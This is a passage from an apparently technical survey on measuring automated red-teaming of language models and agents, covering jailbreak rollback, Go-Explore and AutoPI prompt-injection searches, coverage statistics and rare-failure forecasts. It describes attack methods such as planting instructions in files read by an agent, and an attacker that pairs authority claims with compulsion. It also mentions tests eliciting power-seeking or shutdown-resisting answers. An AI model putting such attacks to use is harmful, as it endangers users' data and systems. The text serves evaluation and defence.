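X-Teaming could retry each turn three times in both settings, so the retry limit cannot explain its losses. The ban on restarts is an obvious cause, but the cap on messages may have mattered too. A five-turn conversation with three retries at every turn takes 20 messages, twice the limited setting's cap, so some conversations may have ended before the last turn. Even in the generous setting, 50 messages were enough for ten full conversations only if no turn needed a retry.

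The results for Chain of Attack are also ambiguous. The benchmark describes a restart as a return to the first turn or another earlier one, so it is unclear whether the ban on restarts also stopped this attack from backtracking. If it could still backtrack, the attack's losses came from other changes, such as fewer messages and prepared sequences.

### Tests that come closer to isolating rollback

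In one experiment, *SoK* tested persistence without rollback: after a refusal, the attacker repeated the request with minor rewording in the same conversation. This raised the success rate from 12% to 18% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Llama 3.3 70B. Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates gradually, reached 71% and 44% in conversations of similar length. The experiment did not test deleting the refusal before asking again.

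*Reject, Remember, Retry* compared attackers that deleted failed turns with attackers that did not. Each request got five runs of up to 20 messages, counting those later deleted. The full attack deleted turns that did not raise the risk score, while a separate model kept a summary of what had failed and why for the attacker to use. The paper also tested versions of this attack with parts changed.

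| Failed turn in the target's history | Attacker's record of the failure | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Running summary | 51.1% |
| Deleted | Judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Deleted | None | 36.1% |
| Kept | Running summary | 35.6% |

Comparing the two attackers that kept a running summary gives the best measure of rollback here. The one that deleted failed turns had a success rate 15.5 points higher, with the same message limit. But an attacker that deleted failed turns without keeping a summary did no better than one that kept both the failed turns and a summary.

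That result casts doubt on the simple rollback model's assumption that every new message from the same state has a fresh 20% chance of success. *Reject, Remember, Retry* suggests that an attacker with no record of the last failure may return to a good state and write nearly the same message again. To benefit from rollback, the attacker still needs to try a different message.

The 15.5 points are a rough estimate, averaged from one test on HarmBench with GPT-4o and another on a shorter list with Llama 3 8B. The published rates for the shorter list are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies 15 requests, so one request can move the average by more than 3 points. Keeping every turn also produced longer conversations, and the deletion rule removed partly successful turns as well as refusals. The experiment still shows that rollback can matter at a fixed budget, at least for an attacker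 that remembers its failures.

Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, offer weaker evidence. They moved X-Teaming into a system in which an AI agent controls the conversation and can delete failed exchanges (rollback). On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 65% to 76%. The new version succeeded on 47 requests where the original had failed, and failed on 25 where the original had succeeded. In 36 of the 47, the agent used rollback before succeeding.

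Those 36 cases are suggestive, particularly since the largest gains came on requests that targets often refuse. But the new agent differed from the old one in more than rollback, and Dou and Yang do not report how often rollback preceded a failure. If the agent rolled back in most conversations, we would expect most successes to include rollback even if it didn't help. They also compared their version of Crescendo with the one in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. Their version succeeded on 91% of requests, compared with 87.5% for PyRIT's. It succeeded on 22 requests where PyRIT's failed and failed on 15 where PyRIT's succeeded, a difference that chance could easily produce.

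### An experiment that would isolate rollback

*SoK* sought to test the parts of branching attacks separately but found no suitable public implementation. The experiment would be fairly simple. A tester would make three versions of one attack that differ only in what happens after a failed turn. One would continue the conversation with the refusal still in it, another would restart from an empty conversation, and the third would roll back to the last good state.

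All three versions would need the same attacking model, the same record of past failures and the same rule for deciding that a turn had failed. They should also share one strategy, so that a restart doesn't introduce a new plan. Every message to the target would count towards a common limit of, say, 50, including messages that the attacker later deletes or sends to rebuild a conversation. A fourth version that rolls back without a record of its failures would show how much of the benefit depends on memory.

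The tester should save every response and keep each attack running after the first flagged success, because stopping early may have lowered Foot-in-the-Door's score. A stricter judge or a person could then check the later responses too. The tester could also use the saved runs to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget, by counting successes after ten messages, twenty and so on.

With 159 requests and success rates near 50%, two versions would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The sample is therefore large enough to detect an effect as large as the 15.5 points in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. Running each version several times per request would help reveal smaller effects.

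If continuing after a refusal worked as well as rolling back, refusals in the history would do little to protect the target. If restarting worked as well as rolling back, the early turns would add little or be easy to repeat, and a developer could test with plain repeated conversations. If rolling back worked clearly better than restarting, even a long series of fresh conversations would underestimate what an attacker can do with the same number of messages.

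## Go-Explore and AutoPI: measuring coverage of agent states and attack techniques

Suppose one attacker succeeds on 80 requests with a single trick, and another succeeds on the same 80 with twenty different tricks. Both have the same ASR@N, because it measures coverage of requests. But blocking the single trick stops the first attacker and barely affects the second. To learn how many different weaknesses a target has, a tester also needs to measure coverage of states or attack techniques, which requires a rule for deciding when two states or two attacks count as the same.

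Much of the work on such rules concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to read email, edit files or browse the web for a user. Agents read text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. An agent that follows those instructions might delete a file or send private data to the attacker. An agent's state includes the conversation, the tools it has used and their results.

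### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore is a search method that first became known for mastering difficult video games. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, describe the original version. The program starts with an archive that contains only the opening state of the game, then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a promising state from the archive, such as one it has rarely visited, and resets the game to that state.
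2. It explores from there with a series of random actions.
3. It adds any new states to the archive.

The archive prevents two common failures: detachment, in which a search loses the route to a good state it found earlier, and derailment, in which it starts exploring again before getting back to that state. Tree searches such as TAP drop most of their branches after each round, but Go-Explore can return to a state that looked unpromising twenty rounds earlier.

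The third step depends on what counts as new. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring rooms and collecting keys, nearly every frame differs from the last by a few pixels. Go-Explore therefore groups similar states into a cell, for example by shrinking the screen image until small differences disappear. The program misses real discoveries if the cells are too large, and fills the archive with near copies if they are too small.

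Lu and colleagues replaced the handmade rules with GPT-4's judgment of whether each state was "interestingly new". This version solved all 100 problems in an arithmetic puzzle, 70.8% faster than the best conventional search. It is better suited to finding solutions than to measuring coverage, because the standard for what counts as interesting can shift as the archive grows.

### When two refusals are the same state

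In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Go-Explore to attack an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could handle files and email, run commands and use the web. They planted files containing malicious instructions and used the search to test whether different sequences of user messages would lead the agent to read the files and obey. They made 28 runs, none longer than three minutes.

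The paper's simplest definition of a state used only the names of the tools the agent had called. An agent that refuses usually calls no tools, so its refusal to delete a file looks identical to its refusal to send out private data. In the paper's illustration of this problem, 96% of attack intents fell into a single cell.

The finer definition also included the tools' inputs and outputs and the last three messages. Suppose a tester sends 100 different harmful requests and the agent refuses 96. Under the coarse definition, the refusals would share one cell, so the test would cover at most five cells. The same test would cover 100 under the finer definition.

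The coarse count measures what the agent has done. A tester can raise the fine count indefinitely by rewording one message, without changing the agent's behaviour, so that count mostly measures what the tester has asked. A compromise would be to group messages by their harmful goal, so that refusals of two different goals count separately but refusals of two wordings of the same goal count once. A figure such as "500 states visited" means little without the definition of a state used to count them.

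### Sixteen findings or none

Bhatt and colleagues compared the two definitions, with five random seeds for each. They counted findings, meaning episodes in which an automatic rule flagged possibly dangerous behaviour.

| Random seed | Coarse definition | Fine definition |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The fine definition has the higher average only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both definitions average 1.75. A tester who ran only seed 42 would have concluded that the fine definition was eight times better, and one who ran only seed 123 would have reported no findings.

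The researchers counted a finding as a verified attack only if the agent read a planted instruction, immediately performed a dangerous action and completed it. Between 70% and 90% of findings failed this test. The results for a separate experiment list a run with the fine definition, the same time limit and seed 42 that also had 16 findings, none of them a verified attack.

Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless recommend the coarse definition, because a run that used it produced six verified attacks while runs with finer definitions produced none. But that run lasted 150 seconds and used an input filter, while the fine-definition runs it is compared with lasted 90 seconds without one. The coarse-definition run also used only one seed, and results vary so much between seeds that the comparison can't show which definition works better.

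They suggest that averaging three or four seeds is enough for a stable estimate, but warn that they tried only one order of seeds. That warning is important because, if we add the fine-definition results in reverse order, the running average goes from 2.0 to 3.0, 2.3 and 1.75, and looks fairly settled before seed 42 raises it to 4.6. When successes are rare, a tester should report every run and a combined list of findings, because an average hides the one run that found something.

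### More attacks, but no new types

In a separate test, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 agents with different seeds for 60 seconds each. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents, while the number of successful attacks kept rising, from 10 to 54 at 100 agents. The paper also reports 10 successful attacks at 50 agents, so the shape of the rise is unclear.

A defence can also look harmful when judged by the number of attacks found but helpful when judged by the number of attack types. 50 agents found 27 attacks with an input filter in place and 10 without it. All 27 were of one type, making the agent write something it should not have, so the filter may have stopped the other three types. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the search then concentrated on the only type that still worked.

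The run with 100 agents levelled off at four types, but the paper's tables use five labels across all the experiments: writing data, sending email, running commands, executing code remotely and reading secrets. That run therefore missed at least one type that worked elsewhere.

These types are also very broad, and they describe what the agent did, not how the attacker persuaded it. Fifty file-writing attacks might therefore all use the same trick. The target was also a small model that is now more than two years old, so the plateau at 20 agents should not serve as a guide to how many runs a current system needs.

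### Counting techniques with AutoPI

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, measure how many different tricks work. They sort prompt injections with a taxonomy they had published earlier, PIAtlas, which has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It classifies attacks by how the attacker constructs the hidden instruction, whatever its goal. One class covers social pressure, for instance, and another covers text disguised as coming from a trusted source. Their measure is

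technique coverage = techniques with at least one success / techniques in the taxonomy

A target is only as safe as its response to the class of attack techniques it handles worst. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a determined attacker who uses only techniques from class c. A test that covers some of the classes measures the lowest R(c) among them. The lowest R(c) over all classes cannot be higher, so leaving out a class can make the target look safer than it is, but never less safe.

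Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's testing. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one specified technique, that figure fell to 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique too, but evidently did not make full use of it.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries the benchmark's standard attack. A language model then writes one injection for each of the taxonomy's 132 sub-techniques. If an injection fails, a judge model explains why, and the first model writes up to three new versions with the same sub-technique. The search stops at the first success or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

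AutoPI was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 scenarios in four groups. Each scenario pairs a normal user task with a harmful goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The tests also included three rival attackers: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance; CtH, whose attacking model was trained against a series of increasingly resistant targets; and AutoDojo, in which a language model improves its attacks as it goes. A second version of AutoPI only rewrote the benchmark's standard attack, without using the taxonomy.

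| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | ASR, all four groups | ASR, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, rewrites only | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | not run | 62.2% |

The attack success rates were measured with roughly equal compute for each method, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The coverage figures come from longer runs, which gave the competing methods more chances to find new techniques.

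CtH succeeded on about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but used far fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. CtH is therefore better for estimating how often a strong attacker would succeed, while AutoPI is better for producing a varied set of attacks to train a defence.

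Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar trade-off in ASPIRE, another automated red-teamer. A version that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

### How much of AutoPI's lead is real

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. On average, AutoPI's sample contained 22.9 techniques, PIMiner's 20.4, AutoDojo's 18.9 and CtH's 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5.

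This comparison somewhat understates the variety of AutoPI's attacks. The benchmark's standard attack works on 98 scenarios, and AutoPI tries nothing further on those, so nearly a quarter of its successes are copies of that attack. On the remaining scenarios, with 132 successes counted for each method, AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner averaged 20.8.

The samples also show which attackers were finding few new techniques. Going from 98 labelled successes to PIMiner's full total of roughly 560 added fewer than two techniques, while going from 98 to about 400 for AutoPI added eight.

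A more basic objection is that AutoPI takes its attacks from the same taxonomy that measures their variety, and that the same two people wrote both. They dealt with this partly by having three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful attack from its text alone, with its source hidden. They also measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning, which doesn't involve the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's attacks were slightly further apart by one language model's measure, and PIMiner's were further apart by another's. On the scenarios where the standard attack failed, AutoPI's were further apart by both. So AutoPI's attacks seem more varied, but the size of its lead depends on the measure.

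Another weakness of the labels is that an attack combining five techniques gets credit for all five, even if only one persuaded the agent. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark with 41 scenarios, a set of eight successful PIMiner attacks contained 16.9 distinct techniques on average, compared with 8.8 for AutoPI. But PIMiner's attacks had about five labels each, while AutoPI's had fewer than two. To find out which techniques work, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and repeat the attack.

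Technique coverage is hardest to interpret when the target is strong, because few attacks succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded on 6 of 97 scenarios, covering five of the six technique classes. CtH covered four, PIMiner two and AutoDojo one. The paper describes this as 25% to 400% higher coverage, but each attacker had only four to six successes, and all four of AutoDojo's used the same text. The standard attack alone succeeded on four scenarios.

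A low figure can also mean that the target resists the attacks well. AutoPI tried nearly every sub-technique on the 91 scenarios where it failed, so a technique with no successes probably doesn't work well against Haiku. For the other attackers, a lack of successes might mean that they never tried the technique. Testers should therefore report both the share of techniques they tried and the share that worked.

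### Why attackers repeat themselves

Most automated attackers earn a reward for each success, which encourages them to reuse what worked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI. GPT-Red is an attacking model that trains by self-play. It earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defending model earns one for resisting the injection and finishing its task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

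They solved this by training against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the original collapse and judged the variety of the attacks by reading them, so it is hard to say how much the extra defenders helped.

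Repetitive attacks can weaken a defence trained on them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

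The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. With so few tasks, that gap could be chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the study's four setups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools reusing the same tricks. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The study's own system, PIPETTE, instead gives an attacker extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before.

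The two collections may have differed in more than variety, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite a separate result consistent with this one. Adding attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

To avoid repetition, *AutoRedClaw* counts its successes for each combination of risk and strategy and summarizes the patterns that recur. It then instructs the attack generator to avoid those patterns and concentrate on neglected combinations.

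The coverage figures given earlier, more than 95 of 108 pairs in one setting and more than 65 in the other, probably took fewer successes than the 500 in the paper's text, because its graph counts generated attacks, including failures. The graph is more plausible, because even 1,500 generated attacks produced only about 690 successes in the first setting and 300 in the second. At those rates, 500 generated attacks would produce about 230 and 100 successes. If every success fell on one of the 108 pairs at random, we would expect them to fill

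108 × [1 − (107/108)^230] ≈ 95 pairs

in the first setting and 65 in the second, almost exactly what *AutoRedClaw* reports. Its successes were therefore spread about as evenly as random draws, which is much better than returning to a few favourites. But the calculation also shows how quickly a grid of this size fills by chance. A pair counts as covered after one success, however many other attacks of that kind remain undiscovered.

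### The instructions also limit the search

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much red-teaming results depend on what red-teamers are told to look for. They took five sets of instructions from real red-team exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. An attacking model followed each of the 45 versions to attack five open models, and 20,812 attempts produced usable results.

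In the study, instruction choices accounted for nearly as much variation in attack success as the choice of target. Most of the variation from instructions came from which harm they named. A typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, a change of harm by 1.24, and a change to another of the five templates by 1.16. These changes would raise a success rate of 17%, about average for this study, to 21%, 20% and 19% respectively.

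The figure for templates is too low in one respect, because the analysis counts two of their features separately. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without. But these features never varied between versions of the same template, so something else about those five templates could explain the differences. Three kinds of harm and five targets, all from two model families, are also too few to measure typical variation precisely. The choice of target could easily matter more with a wider range of targets.

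More specific instructions helped for some harms but not for others. As detail increased, success rates for harms to people's autonomy fell from 19.2% to 15.3%, while those for psychological harm dipped and then rose from 20.7% to 22.7%. Red-teamers who find little of a particular harm may therefore have a safe target or unhelpful instructions. If the instructions never mention a harm, even a long search may not test for it. For this reason, Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them.

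### The Good–Turing estimate

A search that has stopped finding new types may be complete, or it may need more time. Ecologists, whose samples rarely contain every species, use a method that helps to estimate how much a search is still missing. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good later published it.

Suppose a tester has 100 successful attacks and sorts them into types. Six types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new type is

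f₁ / n = 6 / 100 = 6%

where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of types seen once.

This works because, if the successes are independent draws from the same search, any of the 100 was equally likely to come last. A success picked at random has a 6% chance of being the only one of its type, and it would then have been a discovery if it had come last. So the 100th success had about a 6% chance of being a discovery, and the chance for the 101st is nearly the same.

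The same result follows from algebra. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the search's successes, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n successes is the sum of n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which equals the chance that the next success after n − 1 others is of a new type.

The result is the share of future successes that will be of new types, which doesn't determine how many new types there are. A share of 6% could mean 60 types that each account for 0.1%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which applies the method to the different answers a language model gives to a question, includes a simple estimate of the total number of types, which is the number seen divided by 1 − f₁/n. With 20 types seen, that gives 20/0.94, or about 21, which would be far too low if there were 60 rare types left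 to find.

The 6% also applies only to the near future, because each discovery leaves fewer types to find. For longer forecasts, statisticians use the Good–Toulmin formula. If the tester collects t times as many additional successes as before, the expected number of new types is

t · f₁ − t² · f₂ + t³ · f₃ − …

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice, and so on. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains, this performs well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond it. At t = 10, one extra type in the group seen three times changes the forecast by 1,000 types. A hundred successes can therefore support a forecast for the next hundred, but not for the next thousand. Smoothed versions of the formula extend the range somewhat. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet mentioned.

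Software testers have used Good–Turing for years to decide when to stop. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software with many automatically generated inputs. Each kind of behaviour counts as a species. If no input has caused an error yet, an error would be a new species, so the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. A red-teamer can use the same reasoning for a kind of attack that has not yet succeeded.

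Attacks raise two complications. First, one attack can combine several techniques, just as one software input can belong to several species (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). The tester should then count the successes that contain at least one technique found in no other success. The earlier argument about setting aside a random success still applies.

Second, successes within one search are rarely independent. Go-Explore returns to states it has already found, and AutoRedClaw avoids types it has already covered. Testers can get around this by treating each complete run, with its own random seed, as one draw, so that only the runs have to be independent of each other. If three types each appear in only one of 20 runs, the next run should add about 3/20, or 0.15, new types.

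Judge errors can distort the estimate, because a false success may look like a new type that appears once. The tester can check for this with little reading. In the example with 100 successes, a person needs to read only six attacks to confirm the types that determine the result.

The method does not account for attacks that the search cannot produce, because both the argument and the algebra assume that the next success comes from the same search as the earlier ones. The version of AutoPI that only rewrote the standard attack found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts per scenario, and up to 501 more attempts per scenario added none. The full version found 12 techniques that the rewrites never used.

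The full version had gaps too, never succeeding with three techniques that worked for at least one of its rivals: splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion. Together, it and its three rivals succeeded with all 34 techniques in the taxonomy, although none did so alone. Those 34 still don't cover every possible attack, since AutoPI leaves out computer-optimized strings, attacks hidden in images and any choice of where to place the text. A tester whose Good–Turing estimate is close to zero will therefore probably learn more from a different kind of attacker than from running the same one for longer.

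## Rare failures: what a clean test rules out, and how forecasts go further

A Good–Turing estimate requires some successes, and many tests end without any. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts at one request and the target refuses every time. The measured success rate is 0%, but a target that complies with 1% of attempts would also refuse all 100 in 37% of such tests.

To see what the test does rule out, we can ask how high the success probability, p, could be before a clean record became implausible. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

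p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no failures in n = 100 independent runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on p, its probability of failure per run, is 2.95%. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

At the upper bound of 2.95%, another 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 95%. After a clean test of any length, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did could still have a 95% chance of success, because the bound is the rate at which that many attempts all fail 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is at most 5%, a tester needs log 0.05 / log 0.95, or about 58.4, clean attempts for every attempt the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, the tester needs 5,841.

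The bound is a worst case rather than a forecast. If requests vary in difficulty as in the earlier SABER example, with an exponent of 0.4, then after 100 failed attempts at a request, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed.

When some attempts succeed, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate the range for p. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful responses. If p were at the lower end of the 95% interval, the observed number of successes or more would occur 2.5% of the time. If p were at the upper end, that number or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. One success in 100 attempts gives an interval from 0.025% to 5.4%. No successes in 100 gives an interval from 0 to 3.6%. This upper end is above the one-sided limit of 2.95% because each end of a two-sided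 interval gets only half of the 5% error.

The method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time even when successes are rare. But the interval narrows slowly, and ten successes in 10,000 attempts still leave a range from 0.048% to 0.18%.

### What a clean record covers

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If a tester sends ten different messages ten times each to a target that always gives the same answer to the same message, the test contains ten independent attempts, not 100, and the upper bound rises from 2.95% to 26%. Continuations from one dialogue state also provide less information than the same number of fresh conversations.

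A clean record also applies only to the settings tested. Nazeri and colleagues sent one message repeatedly to the same model at two temperatures and got no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

What a clean test rules out also depends on how the tester spreads the attempts across requests. A hundred clean attempts at one request put an upper bound of 2.95% on that request's success probability. One clean attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen requests bounds only the average over requests, which is ASR@1. If 2% of all requests worked every time, such a test would have a 13% chance of including none of them. With 100 clean attempts at each of 100 requests, the tester can count each request's attempts as one trial, which puts an upper bound of 2.95% on ASR@100.

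### Forecasts from messages that fail

A pass-or-fail record usually doesn't distinguish a message that works once in a thousand attempts from one that works once in a billion, because both are recorded as failed attacks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each message was to work and used those probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more messages than they had tested.

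They define a message's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour being tested. Most of their tests concerned 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 different messages asking for harmful information. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic developed them from.

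Measuring such tiny probabilities by sampling responses to so many messages would have taken far too much compute. Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the target model would write exactly that sentence. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the sentence gives this probability without generating any responses.

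The more messages an attacker tries, the higher the elicitation probability of the best one is likely to be. The forecast estimates how fast this maximum grows:

1. Calculate p for each message in the test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of messages that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, plotted against the score.
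4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the best of n messages.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The highest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and the line is straight in one of them, the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues expect that pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main reason to trust it is that it fits the data.

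The line means that −log p for the best message shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in messages. Suppose the best of 100 messages works once in a million attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Another tenfold increase should reduce it by a third again, to 2.67, or a probability of 0.2%. At 100,000 messages it should reach 1.78, or 1.7%. A tester whose best message so far works once in 10,000 attempts can therefore expect a set of 100,000 messages to contain one that works about once in 60.

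### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 messages and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 messages, and for up to 500,000 in one test. The baseline fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the messages instead of only the highest ones. This differs from Biroli's model, in which the logarithm of p itself follows a bell curve. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

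| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the best message | 47 | 235 |
| Share of messages above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one success, with one response per message | 19 | 330 |

A minority of very bad forecasts drives the average error up to a factor of 47. The forecasts of the best message were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the best of 90,000 messages from 900. Larger samples reduced the average error for the best message from a factor of about 105 with 100 messages to 22 with 1,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

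A model can word the same harmful answer in many ways, so checking for one exact sentence misses most of them. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 messages and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared. They kept only topics for which none of the first 100 messages worked more than half the time. The forecasts for the best message were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no later message would beat the best one already seen. When the larger set contained a message that worked more than half the time, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases.

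These errors are smaller partly because the probabilities were much higher to begin with and the forecasts extended at most a hundredfold. The keyword check was also crude, because it would count a refusal that contained the word. Measuring 1,000 messages this way takes 100,000 responses, ten times as many as sending all 10,000 messages once, so the method saves effort only if the tester wants to know about far more than 10,000 messages.

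Jones and colleagues also applied the method to behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of operator instructions for an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or resist shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

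In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write the attack messages, a cheap one or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the best messages from the two models differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100.

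### Many messages or many repeats

All the messages about one chemical pursue the same goal, so they amount to different attempts at one request. If message i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the attacker sends each message once, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one message in a large set succeeds can be high even if each message rarely works. If 10,000 messages each work once in 10,000 attempts, sending each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If instead one message works half the time and the rest never work, the chance is slightly lower, at 50%, but an attacker who finds that message can resend it ten times and succeed at least once with probability 99.9%. A developer therefore needs one forecast for the whole set and another for its best message. SABER forecasts a third quantity, the share of requests on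 which a repeated attack succeeds.

The same formula applies to a service with many users, even if no user repeats a prompt. If the service receives a million messages a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, it will produce one such response a day on average.

All of these forecasts assume that future messages come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues point out that a new group of users, or attackers who adapt their messages to the target's replies, could break this assumption. They did not test such attackers, and their tests covered far fewer messages than the billions that a popular service handles.

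### Measuring a one-in-10,000 failure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the amount of computation needed to measure small probabilities. They first showed how many failures a test misses when it samples only one response per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack technique, to five open models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

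| Target | Harmful when asked once | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single response always used the most probable token, while the 10,000 were sampled at temperature 1, so this difference could explain a small part of the gap. Judge errors could explain more, but the judge flagged any response on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. If the false-flag rate were the same across all responses, it could therefore not be much above 1 in 50,000, and it would explain at most 18 of the 74 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Errors that cluster on one target could explain more.

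Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time by using importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. They make the copy by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing and partly removing it.

A response that the copy is more likely to write than the original must count for less. Its weight is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. With k responses from the copy, the estimate is

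p ≈ (sum of the weights of the harmful responses) / k

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so 20% of the time. In 500 responses from the copy, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's actual rate. With 500 responses from the original model instead, there is a 95% chance that none would be harmful.

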